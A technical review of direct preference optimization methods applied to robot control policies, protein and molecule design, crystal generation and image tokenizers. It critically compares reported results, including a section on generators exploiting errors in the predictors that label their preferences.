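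Training from images on one graphics card took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 hours with P-IQL. CPL trains only a policy, so it used 2.1 million parameters instead of P-IQL's 9.6 million. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even though it collected 3.84 million additional state-action pairs during training.

The labels followed the regret model, which is CPL's main assumption, so these experiments show how well the method works when that assumption holds. They do not test whether people judge by regret. The labels were also calculated with the formula for deterministic dynamics, so the experiments do not test the method's advantage when outcomes are random. The reported success rates come from the peak of each averaged learning curve, but a developer who trains on recorded data and cannot test the policy along the way would not know when to stop training.

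### Scoring actions by distance

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, had already proposed a related method in January 2023, before DPO. It needs no probability densities. For each recorded step, it draws actions ã from the policy and measures how far they lie on average from the recorded action:

d(π, ζ) = average over t of E[‖ã − a_t‖].

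The loss for a pair is −log σ(λ · d(π, ζ_l) − d(π, ζ_w)), which falls when the policy's actions move closer to the winning segment or further from the losing one. Hejna and colleagues adapted the factor λ from this method for CPL.

The policy only has to produce actions through which a gradient can pass, so it can even be a deterministic network. The method doesn't require matching a base measure or computing a normaliser, but it is not derived from the objective J and has no reference model. The distance also depends on the units, so if an action combines millimetres and radians, the developer has to decide how many millimetres count as much as one radian.

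Using plain distances instead of squared ones also changes which action the policy learns. If the winning and losing actions in a state are a distance D apart, the triangle inequality gives d_l ≤ d_w + D. The margin λ · d_l − d_w is therefore at most λD − (1 − λ) · d_w, which is largest when the policy outputs the winner exactly. A fixed-variance Gaussian with the same λ goes past the winner, as the gripper example showed.

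This guarantee does not cover segments that pass through different states. In a state that appears only in the losing segment, the loss favours moving the policy's action as far as possible from the recorded one, and only the action limits or other data prevent this. The same is true of CPL and trajectory DPO with Gaussian policies.

### Results with human labels

An and colleagues tested their method on recorded data from D4RL, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, with between 100 and 500 human preferences per task. Because this is so little feedback, they first trained a classifier to predict which of two segments a person would prefer, then used it to label pairs from the much larger unlabelled dataset. An extra term in the classifier's loss keeps its prediction near 50% for two segments that largely overlap. Without this term, the predicted preference could change sharply between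 almost identical segments.

On six locomotion datasets, policies trained with An and colleagues' method averaged 78.8, where 100 corresponds to an expert. Preference Transformer, which fits a reward model before reinforcement learning, averaged 67.8, and the better of two standard algorithms given the true rewards averaged 85.1. The method's lead over Preference Transformer was largest when controlling a simulated hand with 24 action coordinates that manipulates a pen. There it scored 75.7, compared with 48.0 for Preference Transformer and 52.6 for the better algorithm with true rewards.

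Hejna and colleagues later ran CPL on four of the locomotion datasets with the same classifier and code. They made the policy probabilistic, with a learned variance, and replaced the distance-based loss with their own.

| Dataset | CPL | An and colleagues | Preference Transformer, run by Hejna and colleagues | Preference Transformer, run by An and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 109.2 | 108.6 | 110.2 | 109.8 |
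| Walker, medium-replay | 48.3 | 50.9 | 76.6 | 43.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 109.1 | 107.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 72.4 | 73.2 | 78.9 | 59.7 |

CPL and the distance-based method differ by less than three points on every dataset, so the choice between log-densities and distances seems to matter little here. The classifier and the data probably matter more. The two groups' results for Preference Transformer differ by up to 33 points, so any ranking against it is unreliable. An and colleagues' five runs of Preference Transformer on the second dataset had a standard deviation of 39.8.

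CPL did worst on the walker's medium-replay data. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels there may not follow the regret model, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

### Making an existing policy safer

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparing actions in a single state. It starts from a policy that earns high rewards but often breaks safety limits, and trains it on 100 safe and 20 unsafe recorded trajectories. Each recorded state has only one action, so the method samples a second from the current policy. The recorded action is the winner if its trajectory is safe and the loser if it is unsafe. The loss is the ordinary DPO loss on these pairs, plus a likelihood term −λ · log π_θ(a|s) for the safe actions, where λ is now the weight of that term.

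However, nobody has compared the two actions. The sampled action may well be safer than the recorded one, since a safe trajectory can include risky steps. Verma and colleagues report mismatched labels in about 54% of comparisons early in training on a walking task and 38% later, and in 70% and 62% on a running task. They treat these mismatches as noise, but they count a mismatch whenever the recorded and sampled trajectories have different safety labels, which would also include the contrasts that the method needs.

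The method can tolerate such noise at first because every pair has the weight 0.5 when training starts. The average of ∇log π_θ(a|s) over actions drawn from π_θ is zero. The sampled actions therefore drop out of the average update, provided the gradient does not pass through the sampling step. The remaining terms raise the log-probability of the safe actions and lower that of the unsafe ones. The sampled actions affect the average update only once the margins begin to differ.

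The experiments covered twelve simulated tasks with continuous actions. The policy was a variational autoencoder, a network that turns a random code into an action and can represent several ways of acting. Its log-density generally must be approximated. The simulator's cost records determined which trajectories counted as safe, so no person provided labels. The benchmark reports a normalised reward and cost instead of a success rate, and counts a policy as safe if its cost is below 1.

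Across the twelve tasks, the original policy averaged a reward of 0.87 and a cost of 5.65. PREFINE reduced the average cost to 0.36 and met the cost limit on eleven tasks, but the average reward fell to 0.65. Imitating only the safe trajectories gave an average reward of 0.57 and an average cost of 2.14. SafeDICE, an offline imitation method that learns a cost model, gave 0.54 and 0.69. PREFINE kept the original reward on some tasks but not all, although Verma and colleagues describe the original performance as retained. On a simulated ant, the reward stayed at 0.93, while on a task with a rolling ball it fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

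The likelihood term was essential. Without it, the policy became safer still, but its reward fell sharply within the first 10,000 training steps.

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) collect separate feedback on performance and safety. Judges compare two segments by how well the agent did the task, and label each segment safe or unsafe. Their method, PreSa, applies the reference-based CPL loss to the comparisons. To predict the safety label, it computes each segment's discounted sum of log-ratios, subtracts the average sum over the dataset, and applies the logistic function. Training minimises the CPL loss subject to the constraint that the average predicted probability of the correct label is at least δ. A multiplier on the constraint grows when the policy violates the constraint and shrinks otherwise.

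PreSa met the cost limit on 14 of the 17 continuous-action tasks with reported results, using 10,000 simulated comparisons per task. The main baseline fitted separate reward and cost models before training the policy.

| Group of tasks | PreSa: reward | PreSa: cost | Reward and cost models: reward | Reward and cost models: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym (10 tasks) | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.50 |
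| BulletGym (4 tasks) | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.71 |
| MetaDrive (3 tasks) | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.28 |

PreSa is safer on average but earns less reward. If the true costs are available, a simpler method does better on the SafetyGym tasks. Imitating only complete safe trajectories gave a reward of 0.27 and a cost of 0.63 there. The parameter δ gives some control over the trade-off. On a drone task, raising it from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 and the reward from 0.60 to 0.54.

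Gong and colleagues also collected human labels for two simulated driving tasks. People rated 85% of PreSa's trajectories as safe, compared with 77% for CPL trained on a single overall preference and 63% for the method with separate reward and cost models. The evidence for an advantage over CPL is weak because each of the three runs had only ten trajectories per method.

### Vision-language-action models

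A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs them as tokens, so each action has an exact log-probability. Zhang and colleagues used OpenVLA to test the trajectory loss.

The preferences came from programs instead of people. The robot attempted each training task five times. A vision-language model divided the task into stages, such as grasping an object and moving it to a plate, and GPT-4o wrote a cost function for each stage. Each attempt's score combined these costs, whether the attempt succeeded, and the log-probability the policy assigned to it. Training used the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts at each task. For the real robot, this was only 30 trajectories from 15 tasks.

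Each model then attempted 30 real tasks ten times each. The model trained with the trajectory loss succeeded in 50.3% of attempts, compared with 39.3% after DPO on individual steps and 32.3% after supervised fine-tuning alone. On the four tasks most similar to the training data, the rates were 67.5%, 50% and 45% respectively. The larger figures in the paper's abstract, such as a 51.79% improvement on familiar tasks, are relative gains.

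With 300 attempts per model, the 11-point difference between the two preference methods has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of pairs also mattered. In simulation, pairing a random success with a random failure gave a success rate of 34.6%, while using the full score to choose pairs gave 43.1%. Further rounds of data collection raised the rate only slightly, to 44.9% after the third.

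Changing the cost functions changed the robot's priorities. With more weight on avoiding collisions, the collision rate on a set of real tasks was 29.8%, compared with 53.3% under supervised fine-tuning, and the success rate was 54.3%, compared with 34.6%.

*Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that does not need pairs, because a person may take over from a failing robot in a state that the robot never reaches again. The person watches the robot and corrects it with a hand controller. The robot's ten actions before each intervention count as undesirable, and its other actions and the person's corrections count as desirable.

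The loss follows KTO, a method for language models that learns from single outputs marked good or bad. For an action with log-ratio ℓ, training maximises

- λ_D · σ(ℓ − z₀) if the action is desirable,
- λ_U · σ(z₀ − ℓ) if it is undesirable,

where z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference, and λ_D and λ_U are weights. The regret derivation suggests why a single action can be informative. At the optimum, the log-ratio is proportional to the advantage, which already measures an action against what is normal in its state. But this loss does not follow from Bradley–Terry, and z₀ is only a rough substitute for a comparison with another action.

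The token loss ignores the order of the bins, so Xia and colleagues also convert the predicted tokens back to a movement and measure its distance from the recorded one. They give desirable actions more weight when the prediction is far from them, and undesirable actions more weight when it is close.

The main experiments used OpenVLA on four simulated manipulation tasks, with 300 expert demonstrations for the base model and 50 trajectories with human corrections per task. A second set of experiments changed the position, background or texture of a scene and used 20 corrected trajectories.

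| Training of OpenVLA | Success on the four tasks | Success in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.5% | 21.3% |
| Imitation with corrections added | 39.0% | 22.7% |
| Imitation with extra weight on corrections | 39.5% | 18.7% |
| DPO on single actions | 37.0% | 14.0% |
| Trajectory DPO | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| KTO | 43.5% | 24.0% |
| KTO with weights based on movement error | 48.0% | 28.0% |

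With 50 trials per task, the standard error of a difference between two figures in the middle column is about 5 points. The 7.5-point gain over the base model is therefore suggestive, and the 4.5-point gain over KTO could easily be due to chance.

The poor result for DPO is weak evidence of how it would perform on comparisons between real actions, because the researchers created losers by adding Gaussian noise to the base model's predicted actions instead of using the robot's actual failures. Trajectory DPO also gained much less than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. In this study, the winning and losing segments came from different points relative to an intervention, so they generally began in different states and their partition functions did not cancel. This may explain part of the difference, although the tasks and preference labels differed too.

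On a real robot that had to fit a square part onto a stick, the full method succeeded in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 75% for trajectory DPO and 65% for the base model. When the researchers moved the stick, the rates fell to 55%, 40% and 25%. The method also improved π0-FAST, a model that compresses several future movements into a short sequence of tokens, from 68% to 76% on one simulated task and from 64% to 74% on another. Trajectory DPO reduced its success on the same tasks to 48% and 52%. Xia and colleagues tested only models that output tokens. They left diffusion policies, whose log-densities are much harder to compute, to future work.

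## Generators of protein sequences, molecules and crystals

DPO is well suited to inverse folding, the design of an amino-acid sequence for a given protein backbone. Many sequences can fold into the same backbone, so a preferred and a rejected sequence can share that context, and a folding program can rank them in place of a human judge.

Models compute the probability of a protein sequence in different ways. ESM-IF and InstructPLM generate the chain from one end to the other, so its log-probability is an exact sum over positions. The probability from ProteinMPNN depends on the decoding order, so *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* averages it over several random orders, using the same orders for the policy and the reference.

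### One training loop

Xu, Gao and colleagues trained InstructPLM, which has about 7 billion parameters, on CATH 4.2, a standard collection of natural protein structures. For each backbone, the model samples 20 sequences and the program ESMFold predicts their shapes. The sequences are ranked by the TM-score of their predicted shapes against the target. The best sequence is preferred to the eleventh, the second to the twelfth, and so on, giving ten pairs. This avoids the near-tie between the tenth and eleventh that would result from pairing the best with the worst and working inwards.

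The loss is the DPO loss plus a likelihood term for the winners, weighted by λ. After training, the new model can sample again. A frozen copy of it becomes the reference, and the loop repeats.

The researchers added the likelihood term because two sequences for one backbone often share many amino acids, and lowering the losing sequence's probability could also lower the probability of the shared parts. In a model that generates sequences from left to right, the terms for a shared beginning cancel in the margin. After the first difference, shared amino acids follow different prefixes, so their terms no longer cancel.

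The added term made little difference. The average TM-score on unseen backbones rose from 0.77 to 0.81 both with the term (λ = 1) and without it (λ = 0). Training only to imitate the winners raised it to just 0.78, so most of the gain came from also using the losers. On backbones where the original model scored below 0.5, the average rose from 0.37 to 0.45.

With training fixed at 4,000 steps, increasing the number of sequences sampled per backbone to as many as 80 lowered the TM-score. Xu, Gao and colleagues suspect that the larger sets contained too many poor pairs, such as those in which the losing sequence also folds well. The fixed length of training may also have contributed, since with four times as many pairs, the model trains on each one a quarter as often.

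The experiment with repeated rounds used ten test backbones on which the original model did badly, with 200 sequences drawn for each. The average TM-score rose from 0.39 to 0.70. Because the model was trained on these same ten backbones, the result shows how far the method can improve designs for a known target, but not whether the improvement carries over to other proteins.

The same method failed on ProteinMPNN, which has only about a million parameters. Training converged only after the researchers made the task easier and added the natural sequences as preferred examples. They attribute the failure to the model's small size, but Park and colleagues had already trained ProteinMPNN on its own samples, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

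Park and colleagues' study of peptides, from October 2024, used 1,268,412 pairs ranked by OpenFold's predicted shapes. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the model on the peptides' true sequences. They also tested a way to let the policy move further on difficult backbones, which multiplies log π_ref(y|x) in the loss by R(x), the average TM-score of the sequences sampled for that backbone. Working backwards from the changed implicit reward, the optimal policy is then proportional to

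π_ref(y|x)^R(x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

If the samples for a backbone have an average score of 0.5, a sequence 100 times as probable as another under the reference counts as only 10 times as probable. This version scored about 5% higher than ordinary DPO on backbones where the original model did badly, but the gain was close to zero on the easiest backbones.

### Preferences from laboratory measurements

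ProteinDPO (Widatalla, Rafailov and Hie, 2024) was an early use of DPO on proteins. It fine-tunes ESM-IF on preference pairs drawn from protein stability experiments. *De Novo Molecular Design Enabled by Direct Preference Optimization and Curriculum Learning* (2025) describes it as very good at predicting stability, even for large proteins and multi-chain complexes. *Structure-Aware Antibody Design with Affinity-Optimized Inverse Folding* (2025) states that it improved the rate of thermostabilisation in enzymes.

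*EnerBridge-DPO* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also uses measured data, to design protein complexes with low energy. Its generator starts from a rough sequence predicted from the backbone and refines it in 25 steps. Computing the exact likelihood of a sequence would require summing over all the paths that lead to it, so the loss uses prediction errors as a surrogate. To make preference pairs, the researchers randomly matched mutants from the best 10% of one collection with mutants from the worst 10%. In a second collection, they used the best and worst 30% by binding energy. A second loss trains the model to predict the measured energy differences.

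They then designed sequences for 26 complexes and estimated the energies with three programs. Lower values are better.

| Model | FoldX | Rosetta | BA-Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 163.6 | 2,697 | 112.3 |
| Bridge-IF, the same kind of generator without preferences | 163.0 | 2,807 | 83.7 |
| EnerBridge-DPO | 130.0 | 2,780 | 77.5 |

Rong and colleagues describe the new energies as significantly lower than those of all other models, but ProteinMPNN has the lowest average on Rosetta, where the differences are small compared with the standard deviation of more than 3,000 across complexes. BA-Cycle is not fully independent, because it comes from the same work as the formula in the second loss. The comparison does not separate the effects of DPO and the second loss, because the versions with only one of the two losses have no energy results. Nobody tested the designs in a laboratory.

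### Fewer pairs with g-DPO

A set of n measured variants gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 474 variants give 112,101 pairs and 1,833 give almost 1.7 million. In *g-DPO*, Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) argue that many of these pairs are redundant. They cite an experiment in which Widatalla and colleagues chose pairs at fixed distances in the ranking, and most distances worked about as well as random pairs.

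g-DPO selects pairs by the similarity of their sequences. For any group of variants, the union mask is the set of positions at which at least two of them differ. Each variant starts as its own cluster. The program then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger enlarges the union mask least, and stops when the differences would cover too much of the sequence. The final experiments set this limit at 30% of the sequence's length. Training compares only variants from the same cluster.

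The clusters also reduce the computation needed for the likelihoods. The base model is ESM-2, a masked protein language model with 650 million parameters, and a pseudo-log-likelihood normally requires one pass through the network for every position. g-DPO draws four variants from a cluster, hides all the positions in their union mask and runs the network once. Each variant's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its amino acids at the hidden positions, so one pass is enough to score all six pairs among the four variants.

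Unlike the usual pseudo-log-likelihood, this score defines a proper distribution over the hidden positions, with the visible ones as a shared context, so the derivation of DPO applies to it. In the earlier example with two matching positions, AA and BB each had a pseudo-likelihood of 1, for a total of 2. With both positions hidden, each letter has probability 0.5, so AA, AB, BA and BB each get 0.25 and the total is 1. However, this distribution treats the hidden positions as independent, like the robot policy that chose each arm's side separately. The independence does less harm when few positions differ, and in the experiments large groups without clustering gave worse models.

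The researchers tested the method on measured variants of three proteins, with two datasets for one of them.

| Dataset | Variants | Training time, DPO | Training time, g-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody against SARS-CoV-2, heat stability | 462 | 3 h 4 min | 1 h 49 min |
| The same antibody, larger set | 1,833 | 7 h 22 min | 1 h 22 min |
| Trastuzumab fragment, expression | 76 | 1 h 0 min | 19 min |
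| Haloalkane dehalogenase (an enzyme), heat stability | 474 | 7 h 14 min | 2 h 28 min |

The speed-up ranged from 1.7 to 5.4 times and was greatest on the largest dataset. However, the set of 76 variants gained more than the set of 462, so the speed-up depends on how the mutations overlap as well as on their number.

According to the abstract, DPO and g-DPO perform indistinguishably. The predicted properties of their generated sequences differ at the 1% significance level on all three proteins, but the differences are small. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two methods is 0.03 to 0.08, compared with 0.17 to 0.57 between either method and the model before preference training.

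Ferragu and colleagues also made some of the designs in the laboratory and measured the enzyme's heat stability and the trastuzumab fragment's expression. They found no significant difference between DPO and g-DPO, which supports the shortcut. Because the assays compared only these two methods, they do not show how much either improved on the base model.

### Several properties at once

A useful protein must fold correctly, but it may also have to dissolve in water, survive heat and be easy to produce, and these aims can conflict. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment*, which trains a model called MoMPNN, handles these conflicting aims by changing the margin.

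Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of properties, Σ_k w_k · r_k. DPO's formula for the reward then applies to the whole sum. Solving it for one property and inserting the result into Bradley–Terry gives the loss for pairs ranked by property k:

−log σ((m − Σ_{j≠k} w_j · [r_j(x, y_w) − r_j(x, y_l)]) / w_k),

where m is the ordinary DPO margin. For example, take a pair ranked by solubility, with a weight of 0.4 on solubility and 0.6 on the TM-score. If the more soluble sequence has a TM-score 0.2 lower than its rival, the sum is −0.12. At the start of training m is zero, so σ has the argument 0.3 and the weight on the pair is 0.43 instead of 0.5. If the more soluble sequence also has a TM-score 0.2 higher, the weight is 0.57. Pairs whose winner is better on both counts therefore have more influence.

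The base model is ProteinMPNN. In each of 20 rounds, it samples eight sequences per backbone, and a predictor for each property ranks them. This gives at most four pairs per backbone and property, because the method discards pairs whose scores differ too little. Each round then trains for 600 steps with 64 pairs per step, for a total of 768,000 pairs over all rounds, counting repeats.

The next table gives average scores on natural backbones from CATH 4.3 and on new backbones from RFDiffusion, a program that generates protein shapes. All the scores are predictions on a scale from 0 to 1, and the TM-scores come from ESMFold. SolubleMPNN is a version of ProteinMPNN trained only on soluble proteins.

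| Model | Natural: TM-score | Natural: solubility | Natural: heat stability | New: TM-score | New: solubility | New: heat stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProteinMPNN | 0.740 | 0.719 | 0.769 | 0.718 | 0.731 | 0.978 |
| SolubleMPNN | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 0.733 | 0.799 | 0.992 |
| MoMPNN for solubility | 0.739 | 0.852 | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.843 | 0.993 |
| MoMPNN for heat stability | 0.742 | 0.731 | 0.946 | 0.737 | 0.736 | 0.999 |
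| ESM-IF | 0.737 | 0.733 | 0.719 | 0.461 | 0.616 | 0.806 |
| ProteinDPO | 0.667 | 0.629 | 0.357 | 0.296 | 0.596 | 0.145 |

MoMPNN improved the property it targeted without reducing the TM-score by more than 0.001. In a smaller test with two other objectives, summing the scores before forming ordinary DPO pairs lowered the TM-score from 0.823 to 0.811, while the adjusted margin gave 0.825.

ProteinDPO did much worse than its base model ESM-IF, even on predicted heat stability. This does not refute the earlier reports about ProteinDPO, because heat stability was predicted by a sequence classifier rather than measured. But the low TM-scores suggest that the training damaged the model's ability to generate sequences. Comparisons among measured variants may teach a model to rank those variants without constraining the probabilities it assigns to entirely new sequences. ESM-IF already did poorly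 on new backbones, so part of ProteinDPO's weakness on them came from its base model.

### Molecules and antibodies in three dimensions

*De Novo Molecular Design Enabled by Direct Preference Optimization and Curriculum Learning* represents drug molecules as text in SMILES, a notation that writes atoms and bonds as characters, so a language model can compute each string's likelihood exactly. The preference pairs become harder as training proceeds. SMILES records which atoms are bonded, but not their positions inside a target protein's pocket.

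Generators for that task output a mixture of continuous and discrete variables. In *A 3D pocket-aware and affinity-guided diffusion model for lead optimization* (2025), for instance, the atom coordinates are continuous, while the atom and bond types are discrete. With counting as the base measure for the types and volume for the coordinates, the log-ratio splits into a term for the types and a term for the coordinates given the types, as it did for varying numbers of atoms.

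Diffusion models, which turn noise into an output over many steps, do not directly give the coordinate and type terms of the log-ratio. DPO for these models therefore uses a surrogate that combines squared errors for the coordinates with log-probabilities or similar terms for the types. The balance between them depends on the noise scale. Suppose that in one step the policy reduces the error in an atom's position from 0.2 to 0.1 ångström and raises the probability of the correct element from 0.5 to 0.6. The element contributes log 1.2 ≈ 0.18 to the log-ratio. The position contributes 0.03/(2σ²), which is 1.5 for a noise scale σ of 0.1 ångström but only 0.06 for 0.5 ångström. Whether a preference mainly trains atom positions or element types can therefore change from step to step.

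AliDiff applies DPO to a pocket-aware diffusion model and bases its preferences on binding affinity. DecompDPO extends the idea to preferences at several levels of detail, according to *Fine-tuning Pocket-Aware Diffusion Models via Denoising Policy Optimization* (2026). That paper replaces preference pairs with a form of reinforcement learning that has no KL constraint.

Antibody generators can design both the amino-acid types and the three-dimensional structure of the loops that bind the target. DiffAb was the first diffusion model to design both together, according to *Generative Co-Design of Antibody Sequences and Structures via Black-Box Guidance* (2025). AbDPO fine-tunes DiffAb with DPO and computed energies. *Structure-Aware Antibody Design with Affinity-Optimized Inverse Folding* specifies two such energies, total and binding, and argues that no existing DPO model directly targets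 an antibody's true affinity for its target.

### Crystals written as text

A crystal repeats a small unit cell. The cell's side lengths and angles and the positions of its atoms are continuous, while the elements are discrete. *PLaID++* (Xu, Desai and colleagues, 2025) avoids mixing continuous and discrete variables by representing everything as text for Qwen-2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each number becomes a string of digits, so the whole crystal has an exact probability under counting measure.

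However, this is the probability of one description, and a crystal can have several. For example, listing the same atoms in another order gives a different string. The derivation of DPO holds for the strings, but a string's log-ratio is not the crystal's log-ratio.

The researchers compared two notations for crystals. The first lists the coordinates of every atom. The second uses Wyckoff positions, which specify a few atoms and derive the others from the crystal's symmetry. It averages 185.5 tokens per crystal, compared with 214.7 for the first.

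After supervised training on 45,231 known crystals, the model generates 10,000 crystals with no symmetry specified and 1,000 for each of seven symmetry groups. A machine-learned potential called eqV2 relaxes each structure by moving its atoms to a nearby low-energy arrangement, then estimates how far this energy lies above that of the most stable competing materials. Each crystal is classed as stable, nearly stable or unstable based on this estimate. Preference pairs favour crystals in more stable classes over those in less stable ones, and new stable crystals over stable ones already in the reference set. Other pairs favour crystals with the requested symmetry. The policy trained on these pairs becomes the reference policy for the next round.

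The main measure is the percentage of crystals that are stable, unique within the sample and absent from the training data.

| Model | Stable | Stable, unique and new |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, supervised training | 7.20% | 2.81% |
| Wyckoff positions, supervised training | 7.17% | 3.58% |
| Wyckoff positions, repeated supervised training | 9.85% | 4.13% |
| PLaID++ (Wyckoff positions, DPO) | 22.27% | 7.74% |
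| ADiT, the best earlier model | 15.4% | 5.3% |

*DAMi* (2026), an article on fine-tuning crystal generators, warns that stability thresholds and sample sizes vary between studies. Sample size affects the results because duplicates are more common in larger samples. When Xu, Desai and colleagues checked 1,000 of their crystals with a more accurate method, 13% were stable, unique and new, although a slightly smaller share was stable than in the full sample.

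### Losses of diversity

Designers usually want many different candidates because some will fail later tests, but DPO tends to reduce variety. When crystals were written as coordinates, the share that were stable rose from 10.35% after the first round to 15.94% after the third, but the share that were stable, unique and new fell from 2.93% to 1.69% because the model generated more repeats.

Preference pairs cannot easily correct for duplicate outputs, because uniqueness is a property of a whole set of outputs. Xu, Desai and colleagues instead raised the sampling temperature each round, which made the samples for the next set of pairs more varied. When they kept the temperature constant, the share of stable, unique and new crystals began to fall after three or four rounds, even with Wyckoff positions.

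For peptides, Park and colleagues measured diversity as the average fraction of positions at which two sequences for the same backbone differ. On 50 backbones predicted by OpenFold, ordinary DPO reduced it from 0.31 to 0.27. They then added a reward for diversity to the objective J. Let D(y) be the average fraction of positions at which y differs from the policy's own samples, and let α be the weight of the new reward. Since D depends on the policy, the usual solution for the optimum no longer holds. The method therefore computes D from a recent copy of the policy and treats it as fixed. The derivation then goes through as before and replaces the margin m with

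m − α · [D(y_w) − D(y_l)].

A winner that is unusual for the current policy has a smaller margin, so the update on its pair is stronger.

With α = 0.1, diversity rose to 0.32 and the TM-score was 0.67, compared with a TM-score of 0.66 for ordinary DPO. With α = 0.5, the policy moved much further from the reference, and both diversity and TM-score worsened. Park and colleagues used β = 0.5 for ordinary DPO and β = 0.1 for the regularised versions to keep the KL divergences similar, but changing β as well as adding the diversity term makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to that term.

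These figures also come from sampling at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable amino acid. ProteinMPNN's outputs then vary only because its decoding order is random, and ESM-IF, which has a fixed order, scores 0.00 for diversity. Park and colleagues found that their regulariser made the log-probabilities vary more between orders without making the choice at each position more random, so a left-to-right model could not gain diversity this way.

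### Exploiting the predictor

If a program supplies the labels, DPO may teach the generator to produce outputs that the program overrates. A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose the predicted score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are Gaussian under the reference model, with standard deviations s_r and s_e. The optimal policy multiplies the reference by exp(reward/β) · exp(error/β). The average reward then rises by s_r²/β and the average error by s_e²/β, so the real part of the apparent gain is

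s_r² / (s_r² + s_e²).

If the predictor's error has half the standard deviation of the true reward, 80% of the predicted gain is real; if the standard deviations are equal, half is. Changing β changes the size of the gain but not this share. The predictor that labelled the preference pairs cannot reveal the problem when it also scores the designs, but a second predictor with independent errors would show only the real gain on average.

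| Study | Source of the preferences | Judge of the designs |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | OpenFold | Predicted shapes; match with natural sequences |
| Xu, Gao and colleagues | ESMFold | ESMFold; match with natural sequences |
| Rong and colleagues | Measurements of mutants | FoldX, Rosetta and BA-Cycle |
| Ferragu and colleagues | Measurements of mutants | Separate predictors; laboratory assays |
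| *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* | Predictors of shape and other properties | Mostly the same predictors |
| Xu, Desai and colleagues | eqV2 | A different potential; quantum-mechanical calculations |

The crystal study offers the best evidence of a real gain among the studies without laboratory tests. Its 22.27% stability rate comes from eSEN, a different machine-learned potential from the one used to label the pairs. Under density functional theory, the quantum-mechanical method that such potentials approximate, about 19.1% of 1,000 crystals were stable, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. eSEN therefore probably overestimates stability somewhat, but 19.1% is still far above the model's eSEN rate of 7.17% before DPO.

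Some of the protein results also hold when one model provides the training signal and another evaluates the designs. One version of MoMPNN was trained using AlphaFold2's confidence in its predicted structures instead of ESMFold's TM-score. When evaluated with ESMFold, this version had a higher TM-score than ProteinMPNN on new backbones (0.751 against 0.718) but a slightly lower one on natural backbones (0.731 against 0.740). AlphaFold2 and ESMFold were both trained on known protein structures, so they may share some errors.

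In Xu, Gao and colleagues' experiment, the share of positions at which InstructPLM chose the natural amino acid rose from 53.58% to 55.21% after DPO. DPO trained the model only on its own samples, and this measure does not involve ESMFold. Exploiting ESMFold's errors would not be expected to make the sequences more like natural ones.

Other results suggest that part of the gain depends on how it is measured. Park and colleagues' improvement was smaller on experimentally determined structures than on those from OpenFold, and EnerBridge-DPO's clear advantage under FoldX disappeared under Rosetta. Among these studies, only g-DPO's designs were tested in a laboratory assay, and the MoMPNN paper lists the lack of such tests as a limitation.

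Even with an accurate affinity predictor, DPO pairs ranked by affinity alone would not account for specificity, and a drug needs to bind its own target without binding others. *Relation-Aware Equivariant Graph Networks for Epitope-Unknown Antibody Design and Specificity Optimization* (2025) found that optimising antibodies for affinity, by a method other than DPO, tended to produce "universal antibodies" that also bind strongly to other targets.

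Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, tested how well a hand-designed numerical score matched expert judgements of crystals. Ten experts compared the electronic band structures of 200 pairs of crystals, looking for flat bands, in which an electron's energy barely changes with its momentum. The majority agreed with the score for flatness on 83% of the pairs that had a clear answer. The experts tended to depart from the score in similar ways, as 44 of the 45 pairs of experts agreed with each other more often than they would have if their errors around the score were independent.

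The researchers fitted a reward r to 3,504 expert labels. They kept a diffusion model frozen and reweighted its candidates by exp(r) at every denoising step, to target the same kind of reweighted distribution as DPO's optimum. A blinded rater preferred the guided crystals to the unguided ones in 65% of comparisons, excluding ties. Of the 796 generated crystals with the highest fitted reward, 221 had no flat band by the numerical score's criterion. A generator trained on preference pairs ranked by that score would have learned to avoid such crystals.

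Okabe and colleagues also tested whether a crystal's distance from the most stable competing materials, which PLaID++ uses to set its labels, predicts which crystals people have made. Given one synthesised crystal and one known only from computation, choosing the more stable one picked out the synthesised crystal 74% of the time. A reward fitted to the experimental record did so 87% of the time, on compositions absent from its training data.

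## Generators of images, sound, recommendations and predicted states

PLaID++ can compute exact probabilities because it writes each crystal as text. Many image and speech generators can also compute them because they represent a picture or recording as a sequence of symbols from a learned set and predict the symbols one at a time. The DPO loss therefore applies to the sequence as it does to a sentence.

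### Codebooks for pictures and sound

A codebook is a numbered list of vectors. An encoder network computes a vector for each small piece of the input and replaces that vector with the nearest one in the list, whose number becomes the token. A decoder network turns these replacement vectors back into a picture or sound. Developers train the encoder, codebook and decoder together so that the reconstruction resembles the original.

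The image generator LlamaGen produces such tokens row by row. It uses one token for each block of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 256 × 256-pixel picture becomes 256 tokens, and its log-probability is a sum of 256 terms.

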